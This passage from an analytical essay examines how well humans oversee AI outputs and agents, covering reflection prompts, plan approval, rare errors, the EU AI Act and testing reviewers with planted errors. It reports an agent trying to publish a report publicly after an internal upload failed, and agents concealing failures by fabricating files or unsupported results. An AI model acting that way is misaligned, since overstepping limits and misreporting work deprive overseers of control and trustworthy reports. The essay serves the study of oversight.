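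Good evidence also supports varying prompts, at least for warnings. In the three-week experiment, each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and about 1.2% with the varied designs. If the trend had continued, students who saw varied warnings would still have fallen to rejecting about 55% of risky apps, too, after roughly seven weeks. The experiment used 16 versions and rotated them every few days, so a designer would need a steady supply of new ones.

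Changing a prompt's colour or animation gets people to look at it again, which was enough for students who already knew which four permissions to refuse. It would help less when the reviewer has to work out what is wrong. Designers could also vary the question, sometimes asking what the AI assumed and sometimes where a figure came from. Reviewers would then be less likely to develop a stock answer, but they might miss an error because the question they were asked was about something else.

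Anthropic reports that people rejected 39% of plans, which is a reason to consider asking them to approve whole plans instead of each command. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so people see fewer prompts, and a plan is easier to understand than a line of code. Plans also tend to come at a natural break, before the work starts. In an experiment on security messages, people disregarded about 80% of those that interrupted activities such as typing or watching a video, compared with 36% of those that appeared at better moments.

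But the two rejection rates don't show that people judge plans better than commands. Users may reject a sound plan because they thought of something they prefer, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to add a detail. Personal preference matters less with commands. To compare the two, researchers would need to plant errors in both and count how many of the errors people caught.

Approving a plan also can't replace checking what the agent does afterwards, because an agent that runs into a problem may try something that wasn't in the plan. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Even a user who had read the plan carefully would have had no chance to object to that step.

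## How overseeing AI differs from the settings nudge research studied

Someone who approves a coding agent's commands has to find mistakes in work they didn't do, but most research on pauses and nudges studied people who had to catch their own mistakes. A student who answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can check the sum, and many people who share a false headline would doubt it if they thought about it. These people already know enough to correct their first impulse. Overseeing an AI differs in several ways, most of which weaken the case for adding friction.

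### Errors in someone else's work

A reviewer who accepts a wrong AI output may have read it slowly and found it convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses the use of AI agents for safety research, gives a reason to expect this. Developers train models on people's judgements of their outputs, which rewards outputs that look correct. The training therefore tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the rest. The remaining errors may also be unlike the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to look for.

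The paper acknowledges that many errors in current outputs are fairly easy to catch, so its prediction is mainly about harder tasks. If the prediction is right, a second look will often fail for the same reason as the first.

People can also work hard at the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular problems, so they felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. A pause would have given them time for more generic checks. Asking them how that particular code could fail might have helped more, though the study didn't test that.

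The AI's account of its work may be wrong and, unlike a person's mistaken first impulse, may come with fabricated evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results.

### When the AI knows more

Studies of reflection usually assume that people's considered judgement is better than their first impulse. This assumption is often reasonable, but a reviewer's considered judgement can still be worse than the AI's.

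Suppose an AI answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 99% right. A reviewer working alone would get 90% right, and the two make mistakes independently. They would disagree on 1,080 questions, with the AI right on 990 and the reviewer right on 90. A reviewer who always trusted their own judgement would therefore overturn 11 correct answers for every error they fixed. If a reflection prompt raised the reviewer's own accuracy to 95%, they would still overturn about five correct answers for every error they fixed.

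To override such an AI successfully, the reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes the 90 cases from the 990, such as a source document that contradicts the answer or a fact about the patient that the AI never received.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who judged the work of an AI they knew was usually right. In one of its two experiments, people researched an AI's long answers online, and some also got research guidance from the same AI. The paper concludes that it isn't easy to help such judges meaningfully.

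### Rare errors

The AI in the meal experiment was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Researchers plant many errors because otherwise they would need far more participants, but the AI systems that people oversee at work may be wrong much less often. People who look for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in baggage screening research, people detect a smaller share of threats when 2% of bags contain one than when 50% do. They look at fewer objects in each bag, decide sooner that there is nothing to find, and raise fewer false alarms.

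*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew how common these were.

When Epping and colleagues combined the verdicts of seven students by majority vote, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did. Majority voting makes a group more accurate only if each member is right more than half the time.

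A forced delay has failed in this setting too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsuccessful attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including making them wait before they could respond and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. These were visual searches, and nobody knows how closely people who read reports or code follow the same pattern. But it would be optimistic to assume that a prompt works as well when one output in a hundred contains an error as when one in four does.

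### Noticing that the system is failing

Sometimes an overseer's main task is to notice that an AI has stopped working properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone tracks the system's performance over many cases and may decide to retrain it. In its example of an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, radiologists review individual scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's performance.

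Reflection prompts act on one case at a time, so they suit real-time oversight better than noticing changes in an AI's performance across cases. The doctors and students in the study by Schlicker and colleagues mostly failed to notice that their AI was getting worse, even when they had to answer before seeing its diagnosis.

An individual reviewer also catches too few errors to reliably notice when an AI gets worse. Suppose someone reviews 250 outputs a week and catches half of the errors. If the AI's error rate triples from 1% to 3%, the reviewer's weekly catch will rise from about one error to about four, which could easily pass for chance. Forty such reviewers together would go from catching 50 errors a week to 150. An organisation that counts corrections centrally will see that change, whether or not reviewers are made to pause.

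### When friction pays

The accuracy formula shows how much the rarity of errors matters. Suppose a prompt raises r, the share of correct decisions when the AI is wrong, by Δr. It also lowers a, the share of correct decisions when the AI is right, by Δa. Accuracy then changes by

e·Δr − (1 − e)·Δa

where e is the AI's error rate. The prompt raises accuracy only if e·Δr is greater than (1 − e)·Δa, which means that

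e > Δa / (Δa + Δr)

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing had a Δr of 0.19 and a Δa of roughly 0.05, so the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. Δa is uncertain. Break-even would be 14% if Δa were 0.03 and 27% if it were 0.07.

The table shows how these effects would change the results for 10,000 outputs at different error rates. The last column shows how many times worse missing an error must be than spoiling a good output for the prompt to be worthwhile.

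| AI's error rate | Extra errors corrected | Extra good outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 475 | 375 | +1.0 | 0.8 times |
| 10% | 190 | 450 | −2.6 | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 19 | 495 | −4.8 | 26 times |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 | −5.0 | about 260 times |

At an error rate of 1%, the prompt corrects 19 more errors and spoils 495 more good outputs. It would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than about one extra good output in every 500.

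Accuracy is often the wrong goal, however. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary correction. If a missed error costs C times as much as a spoiled good output, the prompt is worthwhile when

C·e·Δr > (1 − e)·Δa

If a missed error does 100 times as much damage as a spoiled output (C = 100), the break-even error rate drops to about 0.26%, or one error in roughly 380 outputs. At a 1% error rate, the same prompt would then be well worth having even though it would lower accuracy by 4.8 points, because 19 missed errors would do as much damage as 1,900 spoiled outputs.

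This calculation leaves out the reviewer's time. Suppose that spoiling a good output creates ten minutes of extra work and missing an error is 100 times as bad. At a 1% error rate, the prompt saves the equivalent of about 84 seconds per output, so a 30-second wait would be worthwhile. At 0.3%, just above break-even, it saves only about four seconds, which is less than the wait would take.

These figures assume that Δr and Δa are the same at every error rate, but both come from an experiment in which the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. When errors are rarer, people may be less willing to believe they have found one, which could reduce Δr. They may also reject fewer good outputs, which could reduce Δa. If both shrink in proportion, break-even stays at 21% because it depends only on their ratio, but the benefit per output gets smaller while the wait stays the same. The effects may also change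 as people pay less attention to the prompt. The loss of 4.8 points therefore illustrates the problem but is not a forecast for any real system.

### Making errors easier to find

A designer can also try to improve r without a prompt. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people overrely on AI when they judge, not necessarily consciously, that checking it isn't worth the effort, and that overreliance is therefore not an inevitable bias.

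A simple version of this idea is that a person checks an output when

e·d·L > c

Here d is the chance that a check would reveal an error, L is what the person loses by missing one, and c is the effort of checking. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and a missed error costs the reviewer $100, then a check is worth 50 cents on average, and a reviewer may have good reason to skip one that takes five minutes.

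Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

With small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve the maze themselves. With the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction with medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find a reliable one. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace every step, and overreliance was higher than with the highlighted route. An exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between written directions and no explanation.

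One version of the display changed the colour of the route after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the AI's wrong answers. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people have little wish to follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

In another study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance on AI. Payment did little to improve people's answers to Lawson and colleagues' reasoning problems, perhaps because many people lacked the knowledge to solve them, whereas anyone can trace a maze with enough effort. Higher stakes should help most when reviewers can find the error.

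Vasconcelos and colleagues describe cognitive forcing functions as another way to change how much extra time or effort thinking takes. If people have to wait 30 seconds anyway, thinking about the problem during the wait takes no extra time. But the wait doesn't make an error easier to see. A display that shows where a route passes through a wall reduces the effort of checking and raises the chance of finding the mistake.

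The maze displays always exposed the AI's errors, and the most effective one practically marked them. Real explanations are rarely so helpful, and Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers relied too much on an AI that explained its verdicts. The maze studies also had no group with a forced delay, so they don't directly show that making checking easier works better than forcing people to wait. Still, easier checking looks more promising for large tasks with errors that people can recognise.

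*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) suggests how much room there is for improvement in real conversations. It analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two large collections. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these replies, without being prompted.

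This figure isn't an estimate of how often people verify what a chatbot tells them. The study left out answers that the user never replied to, and it couldn't detect people who looked something up elsewhere. It also didn't measure whether users questioned the right answers. A reply such as "Are you sure?" counted as scrutiny, although it just asks the same AI again. (A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it had labelled as scrutiny.)

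The study gives clearer evidence about what users could check. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The detection software made mistakes, and the saved records may lack some links. Even after a rough correction for false detections, references to authority were 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. A prompt to "check the sources" would help little when an answer gives the user no source to open.

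Scrutiny was also uneven. In the tenth of longer conversations where users were most sceptical, they questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, perhaps because a failed repair is hard to overlook. A prompt after every answer would interrupt many people who are already checking. Having the AI express uncertainty may not solve this either, because users were only slightly more likely to question answers when it did.

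### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
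- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't mention forced delays or written reasons, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could give its staff a stop button and a lesson on automation bias and still not know whether they would notice a bad output.

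The AI Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks especially weak, since a checklist of cognitive biases didn't improve diagnoses in a study that Lambe and colleagues reviewed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for putting the duty on AI providers, which doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, an employer that gives reviewers ten seconds per case can undo much of the benefit of a careful interface.

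Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each confirms 20% of false matches, 4% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% will when the same faces fool both. Like the students who classified blood cells, reviewers who do the same task under the same conditions may share a bias.

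None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have at least a year to find out which forms of oversight work.

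### Does overseeing an AI make people worse at it?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents not only fail to support effective oversight but also weaken it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee what could go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. People respond by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

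In the longer run, people who hand over their work get less practice at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The better the system, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect the AI. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve any plan that is short and confident, training could produce more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

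The argument about lost skills has mixed support. Some of it comes from users' own reports and from studies of other kinds of automation, and it is unclear how far these apply to agents. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation, and only studies that follow people for months or years could settle the question.

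Reflection prompts are only one part of the remedy the paper proposes. It recommends answer-first procedures and questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", but also automatic checks, scheduled breaks, regular practice without AI, and rewards for careful review. Some of these measures, such as breaks and audits by other people, don't depend on how alert the reviewer is when approving, so they are a useful backup to any prompt. The paper doesn't test this combination of measures.

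### Friction for uncertain or irreversible decisions

The break-even formula suggests using friction selectively. A prompt is more valuable when the output is more likely to be wrong, which raises e, and when a mistake would be hard to undo, which raises C.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Software flags 5,000 actions as risky, and these include 800 of the harmful ones. With the effects from the meal experiment, the outcomes would be:

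| | Extra harmful actions stopped | Extra harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every action | 190 | 4,950 |
| Prompt on flagged actions only | 152 | 210 |

The selective prompt keeps four fifths of the benefit and avoids about 96% of the unnecessary blocks. Reviewers also see one prompt instead of 20, so they may pay more attention to it.

How well this works depends on the quality of the flags. If they are based on the AI's own confidence, its confident mistakes will go through without a prompt. Reviewers may also assume that unflagged actions are safe, and so look less carefully at the 200 harmful actions the software missed.

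Irreversible actions are easier to identify, because a designer can list them without predicting when the AI will make a mistake. Examples include deleting files without a backup, transferring money and publishing a document. For actions that people can easily reverse, an undo button may be better than a prompt. But delay can also do irreversible harm, as in the Penn Medicine trial, where a blocking alert held up urgent treatment. People therefore need a quick way to skip prompts on urgent decisions.

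Few products worked like this in early 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval. Settings that always allow a type of action reduce fatigue but gradually widen what the agent can do unsupervised. Running the agent in a restricted environment limits the damage if someone has set up the restrictions correctly. Screening actions by risk was the only approach whose designers claimed both low fatigue and high security, and no product in general use had adopted it when the survey appeared in May. The automated check that Anthropic made the default in Claude Code in August is a step towards such screening.

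The survey also found that most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line. Better timing won't help much if reviewers can't tell what they are approving.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues called for research into the right amount and timing of cognitive forcing. The experiments since then have mostly compared one type of prompt with another. Designers would learn more from a direct comparison of selective and constant prompts over several weeks. They also need to know how much review each system requires, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

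### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can't easily measure r in ordinary work, because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong, but it can do so by planting known errors among real outputs. Airports already do something similar. Their software projects images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

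A test of a reflection prompt could work as follows:

1. Experts collect real AI outputs and verify that some of them are right. They plant a realistic error in others.
2. The organisation mixes both kinds into the normal flow of work and randomly assigns reviewers to have no prompt, an equally long pause with no question, or the prompt.
3. It records how many planted errors each group corrects, how many of the verified outputs each group spoils, and how long the reviews take.
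4. It repeats the measurement after several months, when the prompt is no longer new.

The pause-only group separates the effect of the question from the effect of the interruption, and the verified outputs show whether the prompt increases underreliance.

A large organisation could run a big enough test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in r from 0.30 to 0.49, each group would need to see about 100 planted errors. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in a from 0.95 to 0.90, each would need about 430 verified outputs. These figures assume that every decision is independent, so the real numbers would be higher. If planted errors made up 1% of the work, each group would have to review about 10,000 outputs to see 100 of them.

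Planting errors also changes how people behave. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added trials that contained a T and then showed students where it was, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. A later experiment suggested that the added trials helped because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. A company that planted errors might therefore improve its oversight without any reflection prompt. A fair test of a prompt needs the same number of planted errors in every group, and all the groups may do better than they would in ordinary work.

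With more ambiguous material, the improvement can come with more false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who classified blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. One fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers, of which either a fifth or half were cancerous. When half were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A T is unmistakable once someone has seen it, but a suspicious cell may still be harmless, and many errors in AI outputs are probably ambiguous in the same way.

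The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for two letters and got better mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra trials. Reviewers who practise on invented citations may similarly get better at spotting those but not at noticing a missing step in a plan. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the projected images at airports sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. Errors that experts think of planting may also be easier to find than those real models make, so an organisation should include past errors that reviewers missed among the planted ones and have experts audit a random sample of accepted outputs.

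*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Testing reviewers during their real work would help fill this gap, but it needs safeguards. A planted error must never reach a patient or customer, and a dangerous command used as a test must not run. Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. Reviewers who expect punishment instead have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so the tests will encourage underreliance.
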